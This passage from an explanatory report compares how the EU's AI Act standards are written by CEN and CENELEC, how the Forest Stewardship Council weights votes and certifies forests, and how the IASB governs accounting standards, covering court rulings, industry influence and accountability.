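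National standards bodies appoint experts, who draft the text in a joint committee. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in 2026 that seven of its officials follow the work as observers. They advise on the law but neither draft nor vote. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members. The procedure resembles ISO's, and many of the texts come from ISO and IEC. According to CEN and CENELEC's 2023 figures, 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones.

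The Commission then assesses the standard against the Act and its own request. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. This endorsement gives the private text legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Following a harmonised standard remains voluntary. A company can show compliance another way, but it then has to build its own case for each requirement, and few companies will want to. For most high-risk systems, the company assesses itself whether or not it follows the standards. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess itself only if it applies the standards in full. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside body. For these products, a harmonised standard can therefore mean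 that nobody independent examines the system before it goes on sale.

If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If CEN and CENELEC deliver nothing usable, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity.

### What the EU's judges decided

In the leading case on the status of these standards, James Elliott Construction blamed cracks in a Dublin building on crushed rock that Irish Asphalt had supplied. Their contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised European standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a text that a private body had written.

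In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law. It reasoned that the Commission starts, manages and monitors the process and decides whether to cite the resulting standard, and that citation gives products that meet the standard a presumption of conformity. The Court also held that this presumption existed to help goods move between countries and did not oblige an Irish court to find that the rock in dispute was good enough under the contract.

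If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. According to *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the case law, the Court had somewhat conveniently avoided the question of free access until two non-profit organisations forced it to answer. In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's lower court, the General Court, upheld the refusal in 2021.

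The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024. According to its press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), there is an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because their legal effects make them part of EU law. The judgment drew on the rule of law and the principle of free access to EU law. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had gone further and proposed that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. The Court did not adopt that proposal, as CEN and CENELEC noted in *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024).

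Copyright matters because national standards bodies sell these texts. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers said the ruling would require "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". ISO and IEC tried to limit the ruling's effect. In December 2024 they asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision, made that September, to release some of their international standards to people who had asked for them. According to the notice of the case, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argued that the ruling on toys covered only harmonised standards, that disclosure would seriously harm their business, and that the Commission had offered no fair compensation. They also objected that disclosure would give the texts to anyone in the world, including people whom EU law does not affect.

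An April 2026 judgment is relevant to both sides of that dispute. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had challenged the ISO method that an EU directive requires for measuring tar and nicotine, because the method takes too little account of how smokers' fingers and lips block part of the filter. According to the Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), access to such a standard must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU must bear the cost. The foundation could not insist on another method, however, because it had been able to read the standard.

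The ruling weakens ISO and IEC's first argument, at least where EU law itself makes their standards compulsory, but it helps their claim for compensation. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and again stressed that the ruling left copyright untouched. If the EU pays, standards bodies will depend less on sales and more on public money, which would give the Commission another way to influence them.

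### Who writes the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can work through the mirror committees of several countries, as it can at ISO. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries support the same point and then realised that they all had the same line manager.

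It is hard to find out who takes part. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no record of the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory therefore made its own count. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles, added people whom others described as members, and checked further online material such as conference biographies. It found 143 people:

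| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. Huawei also had four.

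Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its count is incomplete. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the count would have missed 57. People from companies and consultancies, of whom it found 78, would then make up 39 per cent of the experts if none of those 57 came from such firms, and 68 per cent if all of them did. The group saw no reason to suspect bias in who reports membership online, but that seems optimistic, because consultants, unlike most civil servants, use LinkedIn to find clients and so have more reason to list their membership there.

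The Commission has described the participants in two different ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most of them, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. A year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or whether "independents" include consultants. CEN and CENELEC gave the Ombudsman no figures of their own. In their reply, they described their rules on documents and public enquiries, and said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

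The national committees matter more for the final vote, and the evidence about them is better because some national bodies publish their membership lists. Kroet (2025) noted in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that corporate interests accounted for 56 per cent of the experts in France, 50 per cent in Britain and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Headcounts probably understate the advantage of large companies, because many members do little. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

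Civil society gets more help than it does at ISO. EU law guarantees a place in the process to four organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. They have no vote, but the Commission pays them a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, including AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000. In JTC 21, Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts, though one person at a non-profit had needed nine months just to get access to documents.

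In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including declarations of interest and published affiliations and minutes. The Commission objected that its rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems, which have much of the expertise. This is a fair objection to banning experts with a stake in the standards, but it gives little reason to withhold their names.

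The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that the ruling on toy standards therefore gives nobody a right to see them. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided that question. Anjinho's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The public can read the finished standards free of charge but still cannot find out who proposed or opposed a clause.

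### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August. According to a newsletter by Smith, the work was difficult because the subject was complex, the standards bodies had limited resources, and consensus took time in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards.

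A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 added more than a year to the work on quality management, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. American companies wanted to use that standard to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because risk in the ISO standard is risk to the organisation, while risk in the Act is risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. One expert on both committees said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against profit. When the Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, it found further problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail.

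The delay mattered most to companies that needed the standards to prepare. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including Mistral and Helsing. They warned that companies would have too little time between the publication of the standards and the start of the legal duties.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned these changes could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, since ISO faces the same trade-off between speed and consensus when its committees skip steps.

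Despite the fast track, the private committee did not finish the standards on time, and its delay helped postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU adopted in May 2026, gave the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Rules for uses such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies that do not want the rules have little reason to finish the standards quickly. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected companies of slowing the work on purpose, but there is no good evidence that they did.

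The first AI standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, which covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). The other standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October.

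The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Their developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Earlier in October the Commission had proposed to reform the whole standard-setting system and cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify the role of common specifications and make more use of standards from other organisations.

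### Engineers and fundamental rights

The Act requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, but it doesn't define the word. Corporate Europe Observatory objects that deciding what is acceptable is a political judgement for legislators and judges. Natalia Giorgi of the ETUC accepts that leaving technical details to standards has some advantages, but argues that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights.

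Suppose that a hiring tool shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of female applicants. A standard could set a maximum gap, and a committee of experts would then be deciding how much inequality is acceptable. Or it could leave the limit to the company, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Standards bodies usually prefer rules about process. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, admitted that this can make it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm.

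Under the Commission's assessment criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a committee could do both for a word like "acceptable", because naming a figure would interpret the law and omitting one would leave the choice to the company.

The Commission replies that public authorities keep control. It writes the request, attends the meetings and can refuse to cite the finished standard, while member states and the Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it will use its veto even against a standard with strong industry support. This oversight is an accountability mechanism by Bovens's definition, and a stronger one than ISO's internal appeals, because the forum is a public authority outside the standards body.

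A veto is still much weaker than the power to write the rule. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text satisfies the law, and in the hiring example that content includes the acceptable gap. Each refusal also causes delay. EN 18286 arrived 41 months after the Commission's first request, and the Commission has already postponed the law once, so it will find it harder to reject the next draft. It can write common specifications instead, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate. The Parliament's right to object is limited, because the Commission decides what to do about the objection.

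Courts can correct mistakes only when someone brings a case. A rejected job applicant would have to learn that software had drawn up the shortlist, suspect that it was biased, and find the money to sue a company that had followed the official standard. The two organisations that asked for the toy standards had lawyers and knew exactly what they wanted, but still waited more than five years for the right to read them.

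## The Forest Stewardship Council: equal votes for business, environmental and social members

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a convention to protect the world's forests. Environmental groups, led by the World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF), turned to the timber trade instead. *Global governance through transnational network organizations* (Kern, 2004) describes how 126 participants from 26 countries met in Toronto in 1993 and founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The participants included foresters, timber companies, certifiers, conservationists and Indigenous peoples, but governments had no part in setting the rules.

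The FSC's ten principles for good forestry cover matters such as legal compliance, workers' safety, Indigenous peoples' rights and wildlife monitoring. National working groups adapt the principles to local conditions, with the international office's approval. A landowner who meets them can sell timber under the FSC's label. Companies and campaigners vote directly at the FSC, whereas at ISO and CEN they have to work through a national delegation.

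### Six equal shares of the vote

The FSC has more than 1,000 members, both organisations and individuals. Each belongs to an economic, environmental or social chamber. According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber holds a third of the vote, split equally between members from the global North and the global South. Each of the six resulting sub-chambers therefore has a sixth of the vote, however many members it has.

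Each sub-chamber holds a sixth of the total vote, so a member's weight depends on how many others belong to its sub-chamber. If the southern social sub-chamber had 60 members and the northern economic one had 300, and everyone within a sub-chamber counted equally, each southern social member would hold 1/360 of the total vote (0.28 per cent). That is five times the 1/1,800 (0.056 per cent) that each northern economic member would hold.

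Organisations and individuals do not count equally, however. Organisations share 90 per cent of a sub-chamber's vote and individuals share the other 10 per cent. If a third of the members in both groups are organisations, the weights are:

| Sub-chamber | Each organisation's share of the total vote | Each individual's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 organisations, 40 individuals | 0.75% | 0.042% |
| 100 organisations, 200 individuals | 0.15% | 0.008% |

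Under these weights, the steel makers who packed the American vote on plastic conduit would have gained little from the same tactic. If they had signed up 230 individuals to the northern economic sub-chamber, the recruits and the individuals already there would together have held 1.7 per cent of the total vote.

The system's weak point is how it sorts members into chambers. A forestry consultant could plausibly apply to any of the three, and would gain influence by choosing the one with the fewest members. Any body that copied the system, including one for AI, would have to decide who counts as a company.

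### Passing or blocking a motion

The General Assembly of all members elects the board and is due to meet every three years. Under the rules of procedure that FSC (2025) issued for the latest assembly, a motion needs a simple majority in each chamber and two-thirds of the vote overall, not counting abstentions. Members holding more than half of each chamber's voting power must also take part, and abstaining counts as taking part. A member can hold proxies for up to five organisations and any number of individuals.

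The FSC defines consensus much as ISO does, but it determines whether a motion has consensus by counting votes instead of relying on the judgement of a committee's leaders.

A motion that wins 60 per cent of each chamber fails because it falls short of two-thirds overall. A much more popular motion can still fail if half of one chamber opposes it, and half a chamber is only a sixth of the total vote if everyone takes part. Northern companies could therefore block any motion on their own if they all voted the same way, and so could southern trade unions and community groups if they made up their whole sub-chamber.

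The assembly in Bali in 2022 shows how members use this power. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by a campaign group that investigates illegal logging, gives some of the results, and FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that all four of these motions failed:

| Motion | Overall support | Environmental chamber | Economic chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track volumes of certified wood through the supply chain | 74% | 90% | 46% |
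| Require firms that advertise a supply-chain certificate to handle some certified wood | 69% | 93% | 26% |
| Review performance and culture at the international office | 52% | majority in favour | 29% |
| Change the grounds for expelling members | not given | majority against | 73% |

If the chambers were weighted equally, about 86 per cent of the social chamber must have supported tracking. The economic chamber blocked it by 54 to 46. Earthsight describes the defeat of the motion on the international office as another industry veto, but with 52 per cent support overall, the motion would have failed anyway.

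The veto can also protect critics of the FSC. Earthsight feared that the motion on expulsion would let the FSC remove members who had criticised it, and the social and environmental chambers rejected the motion. But vetoes favour whoever is happier with the existing rules, and the companies were happier with the existing fraud controls.

Once members pass a motion, the board and staff cannot alter it. The board has to carry it out within a reasonable time and report on progress. This makes the board accountable to members, who can both question and replace it. But only members can hold the board to account this way. Observers at the assembly can neither speak nor vote, so a forest village with a grievance has to join or find a member to take up its case.

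### Audits, complaints and expulsion

The FSC leaves inspections to independent certifiers. They assess a forest before issuing a five-year certificate and check the forest again every year. If they find a breach, they send the landowner a corrective action request, and a landowner who doesn't fix a serious problem can lose the certificate. Certifiers also publish a summary of each forest assessment.

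An accreditation company that the FSC set up in 2006 checks the certifiers. People who think a forest doesn't deserve its certificate normally complain to the certifier first and can then go to the accreditation company.

Certification alone would let a company show inspectors one well-run forest while clearing others. The FSC therefore has a Policy for Association, which also covers a company's conduct outside its certified forests. If a complaint shows illegal logging or serious human rights abuses, for example, the FSC can cut ties with the whole company.

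The terms on which such companies may return have become one of the FSC's most disputed subjects. Its rules had long excluded plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994. In 2022 members moved the cutoff to 2020, with large majorities in all three chambers, including 90 per cent support in the environmental chamber. Supporters hoped that companies wanting the label would have to restore forests and compensate the communities they had harmed. The Rainforest Action Network objected that the change could readmit the Indonesian paper groups APP and APRIL, which it said had together cleared more than two million hectares of rainforest.

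Indonesia became the first country to use the FSC's Remedy Framework, the procedure for making such amends. A 2025 motion sought to add safeguards. Soeprihanto (2025), the head of Indonesia's association of forest concession holders, opposed it in the Jakarta Post article *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*, arguing that new requirements would delay a system that already worked. The motion went to a vote but is not among those the FSC lists as passed. The companies that owe the remedy thus had organised representation in the debate, while the communities owed it depended largely on others to speak for them.

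Landowners also choose and pay their own certifiers, so a strict certifier risks losing clients to a more lenient one. Experiments with factory auditors have since tested how much this matters. In 2017, FSC members passed a motion to address threats to the system's integrity, including this conflict of interest. According to Earthsight, a study the FSC then commissioned acknowledged the problem and recommended more research, but in 2021 the FSC raised concerns about higher costs and poor uptake and left the matter unresolved. The FSC also has a financial interest in having more companies certified, because certificate holders pay it an annual fee.

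### Authority drawn from markets

No law obliges a logger to join the FSC. The political scientist Benjamin Cashore called such arrangements "non-state market-driven" governance in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002). In his account, the organisers bypass governments and use the supply chain to reward companies that comply and pressure those that do not.

Pressure to certify wood usually starts with a brand that has a reputation to protect. When campaigners threaten a furniture retailer with a boycott, the retailer asks its importers for certified wood, and they pass the request on to sawmills and, through them, to loggers. Every firm that processes or trades the wood needs a chain-of-custody certificate for the finished furniture to carry the label. Buyers' demand replaces state compulsion, because loggers who refuse lose sales rather than pay a fine.

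Such a scheme has to satisfy landowners, forest companies, manufacturers and the firms that buy from them, according to *Hard Choices, Soft Law*, a book on voluntary standards. Governments matter indirectly, because their laws already regulate most of what happens in a forest. Kern adds that boycotts were a key factor in the FSC's success, since losing a certificate, the FSC's main sanction, matters little to a company whose customers don't ask for one. Kern also found that private certification could not replace forest law and competent officials to enforce it.

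Cashore's account explains only part of the demand for certification in Mexico. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) report in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* that forest owners in the north sought certificates to reach European buyers, as the theory predicts. In the south, government agencies promoted certification because they lacked the staff to enforce their own rules, and they offered participating owners economic and regulatory incentives. Many owners decided that the label was not worth keeping. At least 100 Mexican forests had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 still held one in 2015.

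Market authority is also inherently uneven, because it has much more influence over a logger who exports to a retailer worried about its reputation than over one who sells to local builders. Schepers and Forni (2010), in *Challenges to Legitimacy at the Forest Stewardship Council*, note that the FSC had certified more forest in developed countries than in developing ones, although concern about tropical forests had prompted its creation.

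### What certification changes in the forest

The effect of the FSC label is hard to measure because managers of well-run forests are the most likely to apply, since they need to make few changes to qualify. In a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests, good management that existed before certification would look like an effect of the label.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) tried to isolate the effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico. They used satellite images from 2001 to 2012 to measure annual forest loss in 64 forests that were certified at some point and 2,946 that never were. Their models compared each forest with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between forests, such as a good manager or a remote location. Some models also included only the uncertified forests that most resembled the certified ones, and others left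 out the never-certified forests altogether. They looked for effects before certification, in each year after it, and separately in the north and south. None of these tests detected an effect on deforestation.

The result is weaker evidence of failure than it may sound. In the 2015 version, the average forest in the sample lost only about 0.11 per cent of its area a year, so there was little clearing to prevent. The main estimates pointed to slightly more clearing under certification, but with a wide margin of error. In the model that used matched forests, that margin included a reduction of roughly a quarter. The satellite data also could not show whether loggers had thinned or damaged a forest without clearing it.

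There is other evidence that certification demanded little in Mexico. Blackman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 corrective action requests sent to 35 Mexican forests, which found that most of the requests concerned minor procedural matters. Their literature review also identified six earlier studies that tried to control for better forests' tendency to apply for certification. Five found little or no environmental benefit, and the sixth, in Indonesian Borneo, found less deforestation but more small gaps in the forest.

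Research on wildlife has been more favourable. Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, compared seven pairs of logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, each made up of a certified concession and the nearest similar uncertified one. The team put out 474 automatic cameras, usually for two to three months, and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs showing 55 mammal species.

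| Animals | Encounter rate in certified concessions, compared with uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.5 times as high |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | no difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

Differences in hunting may explain the pattern by size. Hunters prefer large animals, which also breed slowly, and logging roads let hunters into forests they could not reach before. Certified companies have to close old roads, forbid the transport of wild meat and supply their workers with other food, and they employ rangers. The researchers found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

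The study has some weaknesses. The team took no measurements before certification, so pairing the concessions made the land comparable but not the companies. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, which may have cared more about preventing hunting from the start. Camera counts also depend on how much animals move, as well as how many there are. Zwerts also has a stake in the FSC as an individual member of its environmental chamber. Still, the difference in large mammals appeared in every pair and is too big for any of these problems to explain easily.

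The Mexican and African results are compatible. Certified companies in the Congo Basin could act on a specific problem that their competitors often neglected, whereas certified forests in Mexico were losing few trees to begin with. The label probably works best where it requires action that a company would not otherwise take, but there are too few good studies to say how often it does. *Beyond unit-level certification*, a 2026 paper on tropical farming and forestry, still describes direct evidence of benefits for biodiversity as sparse and uses the Congo Basin study as its clear example.

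### Rival labels and departing members

Landowners and timber companies that disliked the FSC's rules could set up their own label. European forest owners founded what became the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which later took in national schemes from other continents, including large ones from Canada and the United States. Many of the schemes that joined had originally asked landowners to measure their performance and review their own objectives, without setting a minimum standard for how they treated the forest. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, likewise sets no minimum standard for the AI systems it covers.

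PEFC is now the world's largest timber certification body. Its growth limits how strict the FSC can be, because a landowner who finds a new FSC rule too expensive can move to PEFC and still sell certified wood, and shoppers rarely know the difference. But PEFC has credibility problems of its own. *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole, 2026) reported in November that PEFC's British arm had agreed to revise its sustainability claims. Friends of the Earth had complained to the Advertising Standards Authority after investigating certified timber from Malaysia.

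Competition put pressure on the FSC from industry, while some of its environmental members thought it had already conceded too much. FERN, a group that campaigns on European forest policy, resigned in 2011. On 26 March 2018 Greenpeace International (2018), a founding member, announced it would not renew its membership. Eco-Business' *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership* reported Greenpeace's view that the FSC was no longer meeting its aims of protecting forests and human rights. Greenpeace also wanted certification schemes to publish maps of the forests they covered and their full assessment reports, so that outsiders could check them.

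Greenpeace's break with the FSC was only partial. National offices could stay, and Greenpeace USA (2018) did, because it thought certification still helped to protect Indigenous rights and woodland caribou in North America. It said the international office had left partly because enforcement was uneven between countries. According to the trade journal TTJ, Greenpeace still advised companies that needed new wood to buy fully FSC-certified material and to make extra checks of their own.

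Moog, Spicer and Böhm offer a more general explanation for such departures. In a case study of the FSC's first two decades, they accept that it brought business, campaigners and communities together to write standards, but argue that it failed to transform commercial forestry or stop the loss of tropical forest. In their view, equal votes cannot make up for unequal resources outside the meeting room. Companies can pay staff to follow every working group, and the market rewards an organisation that certifies quickly.

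The strain on the inspectors supports this argument. In 2008 the FSC's accreditation company had three managers to oversee about 8,000 certificates, and campaigners were already complaining about a backlog of cases. By 2011 there were more than 22,000 certificates and still only three managers. Campaigners who stay in the FSC lend credibility to certificates they distrust, but if they leave, the companies have fewer opponents in the next vote. Moog, Spicer and Böhm conclude that these departures undermine the legitimacy of the whole organisation.

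Moog, Spicer and Böhm are right about resources, and their case is a problem for anyone who relies on formal criteria, such as Mena and Palazzo, who had expected the FSC to do well on both input and output legitimacy. But the complaint about tropical deforestation sets too high a standard. Most of that deforestation is for farming, and no timber label can do much about it. A fairer test is whether certified forests do better than they would have without the label. On that test, the African study, published later, is more encouraging than Moog, Spicer and Böhm were.

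### The FSC's answers and the 2025 assembly

In its reply to Greenpeace, FSC (2018) argued that protecting forests also requires managing them responsibly. It pointed out that other international environmental groups were still members, and that Greenpeace still considered FSC's forest certificate the only one worth recommending. By then FSC had certified almost 200 million hectares. These points did not answer the request for maps and full reports.

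Criticism continued in 2021, when Earthsight and 33 other NGOs signed an open letter asking for systemic reform after investigations had linked certified wood from Russia and Ukraine to illegal logging. The letter did not lead to major changes at the Bali assembly the next year.

The members met again in Panama in October 2025 and voted on 36 of 42 motions (FSC, *Motions Outcomes*, 2025). FSC (2025) lists sixteen that passed. In one, members requested a roadmap for a digital system to control volumes of certified wood, a cautious version of the tracking that the economic chamber blocked in 2022. Others cover criteria for assigning new members to chambers, stronger protection for forests of high conservation value, and easier certification for Indigenous communities.

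Several reforms that critics might have welcomed are missing from the list, including stronger oversight of auditors and a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. If the four chambers had equal shares, each existing chamber's share of the vote would have fallen from a third to a quarter, so all three had a reason to hesitate. A motion to improve the handling of complaints under the Policy for Association was among the six that never reached a vote.

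The members also asked the FSC to seek more recognition for its certificates in international regulation, probably because buyers' demand had not been enough. The FSC had grown up because governments had failed to act, but it now wanted them to endorse its work. Earthsight and other campaigners had urged the EU not to give certification schemes a formal role in its law against imports linked to deforestation, and the 2022 draft did not give them one.

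The most important decision concerned intact forests, large areas without roads or settlements. ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025), an account by the tropical timber industry's association, traces the dispute to a 2014 motion that made certified companies set aside 80 per cent of the intact forest in their concessions. For some, that was more than half of their land. Companies in the Congo Basin gave up certification, and the environmental benefit was doubtful if a less careful company took over the logging. Certified concessions contained at most 7 per cent of the intact forest in the landscapes around them, so even a strict rule could protect only a small part of it.

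Zwerts, lead author of the mammal study, proposed replacing the fixed percentage with monitoring of wildlife and forest condition, and requiring companies to change course if the results were poor. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* describes six months of negotiation with Indigenous peoples, trade unions, governments and WWF before the vote. The motion passed by an overwhelming majority after ten years of deadlock. The negotiation is the best argument for giving every chamber a veto, since a proposal that suited only conservationists or only loggers had no chance of passing.

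It also shows how much the FSC depends on the companies it regulates. Zwerts thought that without the change the FSC would quickly lose all relevance in the Amazon. Environmental members had to weigh a strict rule against the risk that few companies would stay to follow it. The motion left the monitoring indicators to later pilot projects, so members voted without knowing how much intact forest a certified company would be allowed to log.

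## The International Accounting Standards Board: experts under public supervision

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the IFRS Accounting Standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions require companies to use, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The United States has kept its own rules for American companies. The IASB's members, normally fourteen, are experts who vote as individuals, and companies, investors and governments have no vote. The IASB cannot enforce its standards, so it relies on national regulators and the auditors whom companies hire.

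*The IASB standard-setting literature*, Kabir's review of 75 studies published between 2002 and 2023, traces this design to American influence. Until 2001 a committee of representatives wrote international accounting standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the American standard-setter insisted that its successor follow the American model, in which technical skill was the main qualification for a seat.

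### Why accounting rules move money

Suppose a bank has assets of €1,000 million, including €100 million of bonds, and owes €960 million to depositors and lenders. The remaining €40 million is its capital, which absorbs losses. A panic then cuts the market price of the bonds by 30 per cent, although the borrowers are still paying on time. The bank's accounts now depend on how it has to value the bonds:

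| | Bonds at cost | Bonds at market value |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | €100m | €70m |
| Other assets | €900m | €900m |
| Debts | €960m | €960m |
| Capital | €40m | €10m |

The bank owns the same bonds in both cases, but if it reports capital of €10 million, it may have to cancel its dividend, ask shareholders for money or sell assets quickly, which pushes prices down further for other banks. If it reports €40 million, investors may not discover the problem until the bank needs to sell. Reported figures also determine bonuses and whether a company has broken the terms of its loans.

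Much of the political trouble around the IASB has been about when banks must use fair value, the accountants' term for a valuation based on market prices.

### The board, the trustees and the Monitoring Board

The IASB belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation with its main office in London. The Foundation has three layers:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can do | What it cannot do |
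|---|---|---|---|
| IASB | Experts, including former auditors, company accountants, investors and regulators | Choose its projects and decide what the standards require | Make a country adopt a standard or a company obey it |
| Trustees | People from various countries and professions | Appoint IASB members, raise money, and write and oversee the procedure | Decide technical questions |
| Monitoring Board | Nine public authorities | Approve every trustee, review the funding arrangements and refer issues to the IASB | Write, change or block a standard |

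The trustees created the Monitoring Board in 2009. According to IAS Plus' *Monitoring Board*, a page on an accounting news site, they wanted to copy the relationship that national standard-setters usually have with market regulators. Its members include the European Commission, the SEC, China's finance ministry and the British and Japanese financial regulators. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is only an observer.

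If the Monitoring Board refers an issue and the IASB declines to take it up, the trustees should ask the IASB to explain why. The Monitoring Board cannot press further on the standard itself. It has much more power over the trustees, who must report to it every year and cannot take office without its approval. By Bovens's definition, the trustees are accountable to public authorities, but the IASB, which writes the standards, is accountable to those authorities only through the trustees.

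### From agenda consultation to post-implementation review

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), which the trustees revised in April, sets out the IASB's procedure. At least every five years, the IASB must ask the public what it should work on, and it normally allows 120 days for replies. Staff then research possible projects. For a major project, the IASB usually publishes a discussion paper. If it skips this step, it must explain why to the trustees' Due Process Oversight Committee.

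The next stage is an exposure draft, which contains the proposed rules in full. Anyone may comment, and the IASB publishes the letters. Under its handbook, the IASB is supposed to consider the strength of the analysis and evidence, so it doesn't count the letters as votes. If the comments lead to large changes, it has to consider publishing a second draft.

Members debate technical questions in public meetings, which the Foundation streams online, and staff publish most of the papers beforehand. A board of fourteen needs nine votes to issue an exposure draft or a standard, so six members can block one. For this reason, no more than five may meet privately on a technical matter. An abstention counts as a vote against, whereas ISO doesn't count abstentions. Members who dissent must publish their reasons.

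With each new standard, the IASB explains its decisions and responds to the main comments. It must also assess the likely costs and benefits, in a separate report if the standard is a major one. Before the IASB issues a major standard, the oversight committee must confirm that it has reviewed the process. This check is limited because the committee relies on what the IASB and its staff report. The handbook states that there is "currently no intention to verify" this information, on the ground that everyone works openly. The committee can, however, ask the trustees' own staff to look into a particular point.

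The last step is a post-implementation review, after companies have applied a standard internationally for at least two years. The IASB compares the results with what it expected, but it doesn't have to change anything. In December 2025, it decided to review its rules on hedge accounting (IFRS Foundation, 2026), which had caused a dispute with Europe two decades earlier. Kabir found only one study of these reviews, and it did not examine whether they lead to better standards.

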